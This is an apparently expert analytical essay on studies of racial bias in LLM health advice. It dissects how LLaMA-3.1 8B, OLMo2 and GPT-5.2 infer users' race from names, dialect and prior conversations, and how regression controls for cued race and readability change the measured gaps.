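Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic are already almost $1,500 apart. Changing the topic adds about $180 to that difference, while changing the group adds $14 at most. Most of the variation therefore comes from something other than topic or demographics, at least with topics as broad as the 22 that PRISM uses.

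Topic also leaves most of the demographic differences unexplained. Adding it to the medical regressions reduced the influence of the typical demographic variable by 9 to 35 percent. Some of that reduction may not be due to topic acting as a proxy for demographics. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, the researchers gave most participants their opening message, so topic should have less to do with who the participants are. Yet the reductions there are larger on average than in PRISM. ElasticNet may be part of the reason, since adding hundreds of strong predictors can change how much it shrinks the weak ones. Some opening messages also seem to suit one country better than another (one asks about cafes in Pondicherry, in India), which would still link topic to ethnicity.

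### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies find that advice differs between demographic groups when the only information about the user is an earlier conversation. Kearney and colleagues write of different standards of care that could cause significant harm, while Neplenbroek and colleagues call the group differences minimal. The measured differences are much closer in size than these descriptions suggest. A bias of 0.05 in log-odds is about one percentage point, well within the range found in the later study.

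The later study also does not refute the finding that Llama3 treated Black and White users differently on nearly half the questions. It averages 50 answers into one percentage, so opposite differences can cancel out, and only a question-by-question comparison could test the finding.

The main disagreement is about what causes the medical bias. Kearney and colleagues attribute it to the model's hidden inferences about the user's identity, but their regression controls only for the type of conversation and not its topic, so it can't separate the effect of the user's race from the effect of the topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues make topic a more plausible explanation by showing that models infer users' identities poorly and respond strongly to topic, though they don't show that topic accounts for the racial gap in medical advice.

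The selection of questions could also have enlarged the earlier result. Kearney and colleagues kept the questions on which the model's answers were least certain, and a given shift in log-odds changes the probability of Yes most when that probability is near 50 percent. In the log-odds table above, the same coefficient produces a gap about five times as large at 50 percent as at 95 percent.

The sensitivity score could also change substantially. When a model almost always gives the same answer to a question, the regression often fails to converge, and the researchers then count the question as showing no difference. If half of all ordinary health questions had near-certain answers, the share on which Llama3 treats Black and White users differently would fall from a little under a half to a little under a quarter. The bias coefficient is less affected, because a constant shift in log-odds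 is the same size whatever the starting probability.

Neplenbroek and colleagues drew their questions from the same benchmark without selecting again for their own models, so some of the original selection may remain in their results too. Undecided questions are worth studying because a chatbot's Yes or No is most likely to change what someone does when symptoms are borderline. But the figure of nearly half applies to those questions, not to health questions in general.

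## How the model's guess about race is obtained, and how often it says Black

A yes-or-no answer about a symptom doesn't show what race, if any, the model associates with the user. Tonneau and colleagues therefore sent each prompt a second time and asked the model to classify the user's race instead of answering the prompt. The two requests are separate, so the model sees neither response when producing the other. The open-weight models classified every prompt. GPT-5.2 classified a sample of 12,500 prompts per subject (health, salary and legal advice) for each name list and each conversation dataset.

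### What the instruction asks for

The instruction first describes the job as research annotation and the text as a prompt written by a user in the United States. The model is told that "most prompts contain implicit or explicit demographic cues" and is asked to treat the text as data, not as a real person. The prompt, with its cue, comes next. The model must infer the user's most likely race from linguistic patterns, cultural references, health concerns, phrasing and implied background, and reply with one word: Black, White or Unknown.

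The researchers also forbid the model to refuse, hedge or explain. It may answer Unknown only if the text contains no meaningful demographic signal "whatsoever". If it is uncertain between Black and White, they tell it to choose whichever is more plausible "given U.S. population-level language patterns."

This pressure is useful because many chat models are reluctant to guess anyone's race, but it also shapes the guesses. The statement about cues is true of nearly all the dataset, where only 4,440 of the 4.55 million health prompts have no cue. However, people don't normally tell a chat model to look for signs of race before asking it a health question.

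The rule for uncertain cases favours the answer White. Suppose White users outnumber Black users four to one, and a certain name is three times as common among Black users. Someone with that name is still more likely to be White, by four to three, so a model that follows the rule would answer White every time, even if it had taken the name into account.

The list of signals also leaves out names, although nearly 60 percent of the health prompts use a name as the cue. The instruction describes the text as written by the user, but the name appears in a line that the chat service supposedly stored. A model that follows the instruction literally might therefore ignore the name.

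The guess is partly random, because the open-weight models ran at temperature 1 here too. If LLaMA-3.1 8B labels 5 percent of a set of prompts Black, it may be giving that label a probability near 1 for a few names or a small probability for all of them.

### Recall and precision

Recall for Black is the share of Black-cued prompts that the model labels Black. Precision for Black is the share of prompts labelled Black that are Black-cued. On the names from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, LLaMA has a recall of 11.5 percent and a precision of 86.7 percent, so it misses most Black-cued names but is usually right when it labels a prompt Black. Out of 1,000 prompts with Black-cued names and 1,000 with White-cued names, it labels about 133 Black (115 / 0.867), of which 115 are Black-cued and about 18 are White-cued.

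A guess counts as right if it matches the race the researchers meant to signal. If a name is a poor signal of race, low recall is partly due to the name.

The table gives recall for Black, averaged over health, salary and legal prompts. These averages differ by a few tenths of a percentage point from the recall figures published alongside precision, such as the 11.5 percent above.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
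|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE wording | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai | 11.2% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 4.7% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Names from Tzioumis | 4.7% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Conversations from Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.23% |
| Conversations from Zhang and colleagues | 0.13% | 0.0% | 0.20% |

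Unless the prompt states the user's race, all three models usually fail to label a Black-cued user Black. The closest to an exception is the name list from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, where GPT-5.2 labels more than a third of the Black-cued names Black. That list has many names such as Jamarcus, Tyquan and Shameka, while the other two name lists include Byron, Vernon, Mable and Percy, which many people would not take as a sign of race.

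OLMo2's results are the hardest to interpret. The reported rate at which it answers Black rounds to zero when the signal is a name, a dialect or a conversation. It also fails to answer Black for about a third of the prompts that state outright that the user is Black. Weak signals can't explain those failures, because the answer is in the prompt. OLMo2 is evidently poor at following the instruction to guess the user's race, so its guesses are weak evidence of what it detects in a prompt.

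Names affect LLaMA's guesses even though its recall is low. The published precision implies that, on each of the three lists, it labels about 18 in 1,000 White-cued names Black. It labels 115 in 1,000 Black-cued names Black on one list and just under 50 on the other two, so a Black-cued name is between two and a half and six times as likely to be labeled Black. In PRISM, the rates are 17 in 1,000 for conversations by Black users and about 4 in 1,000 for those by White users, but there are only 100 conversations by Black users, so two of them could account for almost all of the higher rate.

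Precision also depends on the racial mix of the data. In the experiment, Black-cued and White-cued names are equally common. If only one user in eight were Black, and LLaMA labelled each group Black at the same rates as in the experiment, about half of the users it labelled Black would be White on the best of the three lists.

### White or Unknown by default

When the open-weight models don't answer Black, they nearly always answer White. The published figures imply that LLaMA labels as White about 85 percent of the Black-cued names from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, about 94 percent of those on the other two lists, and 98 or 99 percent of the conversations by Black users. GPT-5.2 defaults to Unknown instead, despite the instruction to avoid that answer.

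LLaMA's White label is therefore a poor indicator of a prompt's racial cue. Among the name and conversation prompts that it labels White, only 50 to 54 percent were White-cued, and chance would give 50. White is also the reference category in the regressions, so the coefficient for inferred Black measures a somewhat different contrast in each model. For LLaMA, it compares the few prompts labelled Black with nearly all the others, about half of which are Black-cued. For GPT-5.2, it compares prompts labelled Black with a narrower set labelled White, because the model labels most of the uncertain ones Unknown.

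### Higher recall from a more direct question

Language models can do much better at guessing race from names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) explicitly asked six models to choose each voter's race or ethnicity from a list, based on the voter's name and county. The voters lived in Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The Florida sample had 2,500 people from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Recall for Black voters ranged from 43 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest model, to 82 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

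These were ordinary voters, whereas Tonneau and colleagues had picked the names most strongly associated with each group, which should have made guessing easier. But their prompts contained no surname or county, and surnames help a good deal. None of the six models is among the three in the health experiment, and most are larger than LLaMA and OLMo2. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording of the request and how much from the model or the missing surname.

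The prompt's wording has some effect on accuracy. Dasanaike tried six wordings of the same request on part of the Florida sample, and overall accuracy ranged from 75.7 to 81.3 percent. The instruction in the health experiment differs from those six much more than they differ from each other, because it directs attention to phrasing and culture, and because the name appears within a longer text about something else.

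### Who is in LLaMA's "inferred Black" group

The regressions in the health experiment compare prompts by the model's guess, so it matters which prompts LLaMA labels Black. Recall, precision and the row counts give a rough answer. Half of the prompts from each name list and each conversation dataset are Black-cued. Multiplying the number of Black-cued rows by recall gives the correct Black labels, and dividing by precision adds the mistaken ones:

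rows labelled Black ≈ Black-cued rows × recall / precision.

For the names from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, this is 444,000 × 0.115 / 0.867, or about 58,900 rows. The table shows the formula's results for all sources, added up by type of cue.

| Cue | Black-cued rows | Estimated rows labelled Black | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (three lists) | 1,332,000 | 117,800 | 66% |
| Explicit statements | 48,840 | 48,500 | 27% |
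| Conversations (two datasets) | 888,000 | 10,500 | 6% |
| AAVE wording | 4,440 | 700 | under 1% |
| Total | 2,273,280 | 177,500 | |

By this estimate, LLaMA labels the user as Black in about 4 percent of the health prompts. Two thirds of those prompts use a name as the cue, about a quarter state the user's race, and hardly any are written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). About 15 percent of those prompts would contain a cue that the user is White.

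This estimate is limited by the published rates, which pool health, salary and legal prompts. Pooling hardly matters for explicit statements, because recall that averages 99.4 percent over three subjects can't be lower than 98.2 percent in any of them. But for a list of names, an average of 11.2 percent is compatible with anything from 0 to 34 percent on health questions.

The regression results allow a check, and it suggests that names contribute far less to the health group than the table implies. Each coefficient has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. For a small group of rows within a large dataset, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large has half the standard error. One group in LLaMA's health regression has a known size: the 22,200 rows with no cued race, which are the base prompts and the four explicit phrasings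 that omit race. Its standard error is 0.0013. The standard error for inferred Black is 0.0008, which implies a group of about

22,200 × (0.0013 / 0.0008)² ≈ 59,000 rows.

Because the published standard errors are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 48,000 to 72,000, well under half of the 177,500 in the table. About 48,000 rows come from explicit statements, so these would make up at least two thirds of the group and perhaps almost all of it.

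This check assumes ordinary standard errors. The paper doesn't specify which kind it uses, but the same assumption correctly predicts the standard error for cued race. The check also counts only rows that help to estimate the coefficient. If LLaMA labelled every version of a question Black, the check would leave out those rows, but with prompt fixed effects they wouldn't affect the racial gap either.

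The mismatch is probably because LLaMA outputs "Black" less often on health questions than on legal or salary questions. The same calculation gives around 200,000 rows for legal questions and 130,000 for salary questions, although those datasets are only slightly larger than the health dataset.

If the check is right, "inferred Black" is a misleading name for LLaMA's group in the health data, because most of these prompts already say that the user is Black. The name is also misleading for OLMo2, however the figures are read, because OLMo2 answers "Black" only when the prompt explicitly says so.

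### Whether a guess made on request reflects what the model uses

Tonneau and colleagues use the guesses to measure how strongly a cue is associated with a race. They warn that the guesses are not direct evidence of a model's internal representations or of what causes its answers, and that a model's stated judgement may depend on surface features of the text or on how the task is framed.

The guess can depend heavily on framing, as an experiment using text with no signal of race shows. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, collected 212 questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and removed any that contained names, pronouns or specific cultural references. One question asks for tips on travelling alone. They asked 19 models to reason step by step about who wrote each question and to choose between male and female and between Black and White.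 The prompt offered no "Unknown" option, but a model could still decline to choose.

GPT-4.1 gave a gender and a race for every question, often after writing that there were no explicit clues. On the healthcare questions, LLaMA-3.1 8B assigned a demographic label 95 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B did so 8 percent of the time, and Phi-4-mini never did. When the models named a race, it was overwhelmingly White. The default to White therefore occurs even without the health experiment's instruction, although that instruction probably reinforces it.

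LLaMA-3.1 8B gave more Black labels than any other model in the study, often for questions about social justice, diversity or risk. These guesses come from stereotypes about who is interested in a topic, and they can't be meaningfully correct because a neutral question has no known author. Stereotypes could also affect guesses based on the earlier conversations in the health experiment, some of which deal with race directly.

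Panda and colleagues tried a second prompt, which offered "Unknown" as an answer and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Most models made far fewer guesses with this prompt, but the Llama models and the smallest Qwen models changed little. The instruction in the health experiment falls between the two prompts because it offers "Unknown" but discourages its use.

A model may guess a user's race confidently without that guess affecting its other answers. In a further test, Panda and colleagues told four models the race of the person asking and measured the length of the answers. LLaMA-3.1 8B's answers had an average length of 405 for a Black user and 401 for a White user, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four models, Ministral 8B, showed a significant difference by race. Length is a crude measure, because two answers of equal length can give opposite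 advice. Still, the result is consistent with LLaMA readily producing a racial label when asked for one and making little use of race otherwise.

The opposite error is also possible, because a prompt may affect the model through associations with race that never show up in a one-word guess. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for such associations inside three open-weight models, including LLaMA-3.1 8B. They trained probes to recognise which racial or ethnic group a text was about, then searched for neurons (individual units in the network) whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. The texts were toxic statements about minorities and sentences from hospital notes.

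Hu and colleagues found no single place where the models store race. Some of LLaMA's neurons were tied to words that name a group, such as "African", and others to places and culture, such as "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". Hospital notes that only implied a patient was Black, by mentioning a language or country of origin, were associated with words like "Haiti" instead of "Black". When they reversed the activity of selected neurons, some of the models' biased predictions changed, but much of the bias remained.

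Their texts mention race or origin far more openly than most of the health prompts do, and in ordinary conversations Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes did only a little better than chance. Still, the finding makes it plausible that a name like Tyquan could shift LLaMA's advice through associations with a place or a social class, even on a run where LLaMA answers "White" when asked for the user's race.

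## The gap by inferred race, before and after adding cued race

LLaMA-3.1 8B answers Yes to health questions about 8 percentage points more often when it labels the user Black than when it labels the user White. Tonneau and colleagues get almost the same figure whether or not their regression includes cued race. The difference in Yes answers between Black-cued and White-cued prompts is probably less than one percentage point.

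### The two regressions for LLaMA

With inferred race alone, the estimates for LLaMA are

yes rate = level of the question + 0.0816 × (guessed Black) + 0.0157 × (guessed Unknown).

Each bracket is 1 if its description is true of a prompt and 0 otherwise. The level of the question is the yes rate for versions of that base prompt where LLaMA guesses White. If that rate is 0.50 for some symptom, the equation predicts 0.58 for versions where LLaMA guesses Black and 0.52 for versions where it answers Unknown.

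The second regression adds cued race:

yes rate = level of the question + 0.0807 × (guessed Black) + 0.0151 × (guessed Unknown) + 0.0023 × (cued Black) + 0.0541 × (no cued race).

The level now refers to versions with a White cue where LLaMA also guesses White. The equation has separate terms for the guess and the cue, so it gives a prediction for every combination of the two.

| Cued race | LLaMA's guess | Predicted difference from a White-cued prompt guessed White |
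|---|---|---|
| Black | White | +0.2 points |
| White | Black | +8.1 points |
| Black | Black | +8.3 points |
| White | Unknown | +1.5 points |
| None | White | +5.4 points |

LLaMA usually labels a user with a stored name like Tyrone as White. When it does, the predicted yes rate for his weight-loss question is only 0.2 points higher than for a White-cued user also labeled White. When it labels him Black, the rate is 8.3 points higher than for that same White-cued user. Among users with the same label, whether the cue was meant to signal a Black or a White user makes little difference to the predicted yes rate.

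The predictions are averages over 4,440 base prompts, and they assume that a guess of Black is associated with the same increase in Yes answers whatever the cue. Both regressions have an R-squared of 0.003, meaning they account for only 0.3 percent of the variation in LLaMA's answers between versions of the same question. LLaMA labels so few prompts Black that even an 8-point gap for those prompts can't explain much of this variation.

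### Why adding cued race changes so little

When researchers leave a variable out of a regression, the variables that remain absorb part of its effect. The amount depends on how strongly the missing variable is related to the outcome and to the variables that are included. Here, the coefficient for a guess of Black without cued race equals

0.0807 + 0.0023 × *d* + 0.0541 × *n*.

In this formula, *d* is the share of Black-cued prompts among the prompts LLaMA labels Black, minus their share among the prompts it labels White, and *n* is the same difference for prompts with no cued race. Prompts with no cued race make up half a percent of the data, so *n* is close to zero unless LLaMA labels many of them Black.

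The recall and precision figures imply that about 85 percent of the prompts LLaMA labels Black are Black-cued, as are about 49 percent of those it labels White. The second share is high because LLaMA fails to label nearly all the Black-cued names and conversations as Black. The difference between the shares, *d*, is about 0.36, so the coefficient should fall by about 0.0023 × 0.36 = 0.0008. The published coefficient falls by 0.0009.

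LLaMA's coefficient therefore barely changes when cued race is added, for two reasons. First, the guess rarely changes with the cue, so the prompts labelled White are almost evenly split between Black and White cues, and controlling for the cue has little effect on the comparison. Second, the cue has almost no association with the answer once the guess is fixed, so even if *d* had been close to 1, the coefficient would have fallen by only about 0.2 points.

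A small change at this step could still mislead if cued race only started to matter once the researchers added readability. Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016) warns against judging controls by adding them one after another, because if the controls are correlated, the change that each seems to cause depends on the order. His alternative uses the same omitted-variable formula but takes the coefficients from the regression with all the controls. For LLaMA, the cued-Black coefficient in that regression is 0.0038, so cued race contributes 0.0014, or a little over a tenth of a point. Cued race explains almost none of the 8-point gap in either order.

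### OLMo2 and GPT-5.2

The other two models show no such gap in favour of prompts labelled Black. The table gives the percentage-point difference in Yes answers between health prompts that each model labels Black and those it labels White.

| Model | Inferred race alone | With cued race added |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | +8.2 | +8.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Of the two open-weight models, LLaMA answers Yes more often when it labels the user Black, and OLMo2 answers Yes less often. Both differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to random variation in the answers. Someone who had tested only LLaMA might have concluded that small chat models more often advise users to see a doctor when they infer that the user is Black, but the OLMo2 result contradicts that.

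OLMo2's result also comes from an unusual group of prompts. OLMo2 answers Black only when the prompt explicitly states that race, so its "inferred Black" group consists of roughly 32,000 such prompts (65 percent of 48,840). The −1.9-point gap is the difference between this group and the prompts labelled White, nearly all of which contain a name or an earlier conversation instead of an explicit statement of race.

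For GPT-5.2, adding cued race removes the gap, which goes from a statistically significant +1.2 points to −0.2 points, which is not significant. GPT-5.2's guesses follow the cue much more closely in this regression than LLaMA's do in its own, partly because GPT-5.2 answers Unknown when the cue is weak. The sample also contributes, because GPT-5.2 guessed the user's race for only about 95,000 health prompts, and almost 30 percent of those state the user's race explicitly, compared with 2 percent of the full dataset. About three quarters of the Black-cued prompts that it labels Black state the user's race explicitly.

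When the guess and the cue nearly coincide, *d* is close to 1, so leaving out cued race adds almost all of the effect of cued race to the inferred-race coefficient. That coefficient falls by 1.4 points when cued race is added. The only published cued-Black coefficient for GPT-5.2's health answers is close to this, at 1.3 points, though it comes from the regression that also includes readability. GPT-5.2 seems to say Yes slightly more often to Black-cued prompts, whether or not it labels the user Black.

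Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' answers follow their own guesses about race more closely than they follow the cues. LLaMA's health answers fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.2's don't, because its guess doesn't help predict its answers once the cue is accounted for.

### Eight points by guess, under one point by cue

LLaMA labels so few users Black that there can be an 8-point gap by inferred race even when there is almost no gap by cued race. The calculation below is approximate because its recall and precision rates pool health, salary and legal prompts.

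| | Black-cued prompts | White-cued prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Health prompts in the dataset | 2,273,280 | 2,255,520 |
| Estimated number labelled Black | 151,500 | 26,000 |
| Share labelled Black | 6.7% | 1.2% |

Out of 1,000 Black-cued prompts, LLaMA labels about 67 Black. Out of 1,000 White-cued prompts, it labels about 12 Black. The difference is 55 prompts, each with a yes rate about 8.1 points higher, which adds 4.4 Yes answers. The cue's own coefficient adds another 2.3. In total,

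0.0807 × (0.067 − 0.012) + 0.0023 ≈ 0.007,

or about 7 extra Yes answers per thousand for Black-cued prompts. A comparison by guess gives 82 per thousand.

The true figure for health may be even lower. Judging from the standard errors, LLaMA labels only about 59,000 health prompts Black, not the 177,500 used in this calculation. Even if all 59,000 were Black-cued, the share labelled Black would be 2.6 percent, and the total would be about 4 extra Yes answers per thousand.

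Both figures depend on the mix of cues in this dataset, which are mostly names and conversations, so neither measures the advice that Black people actually receive. If most users of a service told the model their race, the model would guess Black far more often for Black users, and the same formula would predict a much larger gap.

Lenders have a similar problem when they want to check their decisions for racial disparities but don't know applicants' race. They can guess it from where applicants live. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) works out how the gap in loan approvals by guessed race differs from the gap by actual race. The difference depends partly on whether, within one race, approval rates differ between people who live mostly among members of their own race and people who don't. If they do, the gap by guessed race can overstate the gap by actual race, because it includes differences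 between neighbourhoods.

In the corresponding comparison for LLaMA, Black-cued prompts that it labels Black get Yes answers 8.1 points more often than Black-cued prompts that it labels White. Cued race is the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The difference could reflect LLaMA's impression of the user's race or just the kind of cue the prompt contains.

### The kind of cue as an explanation

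Prompts that state the user's race provide a test of these two possibilities. In these prompts, LLaMA's guess almost always matches the stated race, so the regression predicts that users described as Black get Yes answers about 8.3 points more often than users described as White.

The actual difference is much smaller. Across all the cues, LLaMA's Black/White outcome ratios for health questions range from 0.983 to 1.025. A ratio of 1.025 means the yes rate is 2.5 percent higher for Black-cued prompts than for White-cued prompts. Since a yes rate can't exceed 100 percent, the difference is at most 2.5 percentage points. So even when LLaMA identifies the user's race almost perfectly, most of the predicted gap does not appear.

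Most of the 8 points could instead come from comparing different kinds of cue. Nearly all the prompts LLaMA labels White contain a name or a conversation, and fewer than one in a hundred contain a statement that the user is White. If the estimate of 59,000 is right, most of the prompts it labels Black contain an explicit statement. Any difference in yes rates between explicit statements and other cues will then look like a racial gap. An invented model that treats Black and White users identically shows how:

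| Cue | Cued race | Guess | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | Black | Black | 90% |
| Explicit statement | White | White | 90% |
| Name or conversation | Black | White | 82% |
| Name or conversation | White | White | 82% |

For each kind of cue, the yes rate is the same for Black and White users. But with the numbers of prompts in the real dataset, the average yes rate is 82.1 percent for prompts labelled White and 90 percent for prompts labelled Black, because names and conversations far outnumber the statements that a user is White. A regression on inferred race alone would give a gap of 7.9 points, and adding cued race would change it to 8.0. Controlling for cued race doesn't remove the gap because names and conversations are split evenly between Black and White users. The regression would need to control for the kind of cue, so that it compared names with names and conversations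 with conversations, but none of the three specifications does this.

This explanation depends on which prompts are in LLaMA's "inferred Black" group. According to the pooled rates, two thirds of them signal race through a name, which would make a real link between the guess and the advice given to users with names such as Tyquan more plausible. But the published R-squared of 0.3 percent is also evidence for the smaller group, which consists mostly of explicit statements. An 8-point gap would account for about 0.7 percent of the variation in answers if 177,500 prompts were labelled Black, but only 0.2 to 0.3 percent if 59,000 were.

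The same problem is clearer in LLaMA's legal answers. The coefficient for a guess of Black is 8.6 points with inferred race alone and 9.4 points with cued race added, an apparent advantage for users labelled Black. But the Black/White outcome ratios for legal questions run from 0.950 to 1.000, so users cued as Black get no more Yes answers than users cued as White, whichever cue is used.

OLMo2's health answers show the reverse. Its outcome ratios run from 1.001 to 1.075, so Black-cued prompts get at least as many Yes answers as White-cued prompts with every cue, but its coefficient for a guess of Black is negative. That guess occurs almost only with explicit statements of race, so the likely reason is that OLMo2 answers Yes less often to prompts with such statements, whichever race they give. The −1.9 points are therefore poor evidence that OLMo2 recommends less care to Black users, and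 the two open-weight models may differ in direction for reasons that have little to do with race.

One estimate based on a single kind of cue does suggest a link between inferred race and the advice. Tonneau and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 4,440 health prompts in AAVE, controlling only for readability. Prompts that LLaMA labelled Black got 6.1 points more Yes answers than those it labelled White. Since every prompt uses the same cue, the gap can't come from differences between explicit statements and names, but it could come from differences between symptoms. Each base prompt has only one AAVE version, so the regression has no prompt fixed effects, and LLaMA may be more likely to guess Black for symptoms that also get more Yes answers.

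### Prompts with no cued race

After the guess of Black, having no cued race has the largest coefficient. For the same guess, LLaMA answers Yes to prompts with no cued race 5.4 points more often than to White-cued prompts and 5.2 points more often than to Black-cued prompts. Black-cued and White-cued prompts differ by only 0.2 points, so the rate of Yes answers varies much more with whether a prompt has a racial cue than with which race the cue signals.

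Four fifths of the prompts with no cued race still contain a cue, which is an explicit statement of the user's gender. These statements closely resemble the format of statements that a user is Black, and prompts with either kind of statement have high yes rates compared with those that use names or conversations. Prompts with no racial information therefore show about two thirds of the advantage of prompts that are both cued and labelled Black (5.4 points out of 8.3). This makes it more likely that the kind of cue accounts for much of the gap by inferred race.

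The earlier conversations added to some prompts may be the main source of the difference. A name or an explicit statement adds about six or seven words to a question, while an earlier conversation adds 140 or more and is usually about a different topic. Conversations make up 39 percent of the White-cued prompts. If names had no effect on LLaMA's answers, conversations would have to lower the yes rate by about 14 points to produce the whole 5.4-point coefficient (5.4 / 0.39).

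A shift of that kind would fit other evidence on LLaMA-3.1 8B. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked three models, including LLaMA, the same questions with and without a real conversation beforehand. In all three models, having a conversation first changed the answers much more than the demographic group of its author did.

Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at individual questions instead of averages. For each base prompt, they measured how far a cue moved a model's answers from its answers without a cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues, where 1 means that two cues move the same questions in the same way. Across the three models and the health, legal and salary questions, the average correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of cue. If a Black man's name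 makes a model more cautious about a symptom, a White man's name almost always does too, but a statement that the user is Black may not.

Part of both correlations is an artefact, because all the shifts for a question share the same baseline. If a model happens to answer No to the version without a cue, every cue will seem to raise its yes rate. But this affects comparisons between races and between kinds of cue alike, so it can't easily explain why one correlation is so much higher than the other.

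The effect of adding a racial cue differs between models. For OLMo2 and GPT-5.2, the coefficient for no cued race is available only from the regression that includes readability. OLMo2 answers Yes to health prompts 2.6 points less often with no cued race than with a White cue, while its difference between Black and White cues is 0.03 points. For GPT-5.2, the two differences are similar in size, at 1.0 point less often with no cued race and 1.3 points more often with a Black cue. In both open-weight models, LLaMA and OLMo2, the presence of a cue matters more than the race it signals, but a cue goes with fewer Yes answers from LLaMA and more from OLMo2.

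## What happens when linguistic features are added

LLaMA-3.1 8B's 8-point gap by inferred race shrinks to 5 points when Tonneau and colleagues add readability to the regression. The prompts that LLaMA labels Black are easier to read than those it labels White, and LLaMA answers Yes more often to easier prompts. Most of the difference in difficulty probably comes from prompts that include earlier conversations, which are much harder to read and which LLaMA almost always labels White.

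### Scoring a prompt by hand

The measure of readability is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. They defined a passage's grade as the reading level at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 percent of the gaps. They then used a regression on 18 passages to set the weights for sentence length and syllables.

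Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but on the 18 passages they used to fit their formula, it misses the tested grade by 2.1 grades on average. For example, a passage on when to salute tested at grade 5.8, and the formula gives 9.3.

The weight-loss question shows how the score works. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" has 9 words and 11 syllables, and "Should I go to the doctor?" has 6 words and 7 syllables. Leaving out the instruction to answer Yes or No, that makes 15 words, 18 syllables and 2 sentences:

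0.39 × 7.5 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59 = 1.5.

The AAVE version uses "done" instead of "have". Both words have one syllable, so the formula again gives a grade of 1.5 despite the change of dialect.

But a few long words can change the grade of such a short text considerably. Asking about "the emergency room" instead of "the doctor" doubles the grade to 3.0.

### How each cue changes the grade

The table shows how much each kind of cue changes the average grade across health, salary and legal prompts combined. Without a cue, the average is 6.05.

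| Cue | Change in grade |
|---|---|
| AAVE wording | −0.65 |
| Names (three lists) | +1.13 to +1.27 |
| Explicit statements | +1.63 |
| Conversations from Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | +4.54 |
| Conversations from Zhang and colleagues | +5.11 |

The kind of cue explains 45 percent of the variance in grade across all prompts. AAVE prompts differ little in grade from Standard American English (SAE) prompts. Both average about 42 words, so if the sentence breaks stay the same, a drop of 0.65 grades amounts to two or three fewer syllables per prompt (0.65 / 11.8 × 42 = 2.3).

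Conversations raise the grade much more, but the chatbot wrote a good part of the text in them. In one PRISM conversation that Neplenbroek and colleagues print, the user asks, "how can i open a portal to other dimension?", which scores about 6. The chatbot's reply, which explains that portals exist only in fiction and recommends reading about string theory, scores between 13 and 14. A prompt that includes a conversation may therefore get a high grade more because of the chatbot's prose than the user's.

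When a prompt states the user's race explicitly, its readability grade depends partly on the racial label. If the memory line counts as a separate sentence, the weight-loss question scores 2.4 with a line saying the user is White and 5.3 with one saying the user is African American, because "African American" has seven syllables. The difference would be smaller in a full prompt, but controlling for readability in these prompts still partly controls for the label, which is odd when estimating a racial gap.

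### The third regression

With the grade included, the estimates for LLaMA's health answers are

yes rate = level of the question + 0.0498 × (guessed Black) + 0.0119 × (guessed Unknown) + 0.0038 × (cued Black) + 0.0210 × (no cued race) − 0.0125 × grade.

Each additional grade goes with 1.25 percentage points fewer Yes answers, so an earlier conversation that raises the grade by 5 would lower the predicted Yes rate by about 6 points. For two versions of a question with the same grade and cued race, LLaMA answers Yes 5.0 points more often if it labels the user Black than if it labels the user White.

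R-squared rises from 0.003 to 0.045. Readability therefore accounts for far more of the variation in LLaMA's answers than the race variables do, but more than 95 percent of the variation remains unexplained.

The table gives the inferred-race coefficient for all three models at each step, in percentage points, and the readability coefficient from the last step.

| Model | Inferred race alone | With cued race | With cued race and grade | Each extra grade |
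|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | +8.2 | +8.1 | +5.0 | −1.25 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.8 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.48 |

Adding readability as a control reduces OLMo2's gap by more than half and leaves GPT-5.2's at zero. LLaMA answers Yes less often to prompts that are harder to read, while OLMo2 and GPT-5.2 answer Yes slightly more often. If difficult language itself made models less likely to recommend a doctor, one would expect the effect to have the same sign in all three. The differing signs make more sense if the readability grade is a proxy for another property of the prompts, such as whether they begin with a conversation.

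### What LLaMA's lost three points imply

The fall in LLaMA's coefficient reveals how much easier its Black-labelled prompts are. The calculation uses the same omitted-variable formula that explained why cued race changed so little. Write *y* for the answer, *B* for a guess of Black and *G* for the grade. The regression with the grade is

*y* = *a* + *b* × *B* + *c* × *G* + error.

The grade itself also differs between prompts labelled Black and White. A second regression describes that difference:

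*G* = *k* + *d* × *B* + remainder.

Here *d* is the average difference in grade between the two labels. Substituting this expression for *G* into the regression for *y* gives

*y* = (*a* + *c* × *k*) + (*b* + *c* × *d*) × *B* + (error + *c* × remainder).

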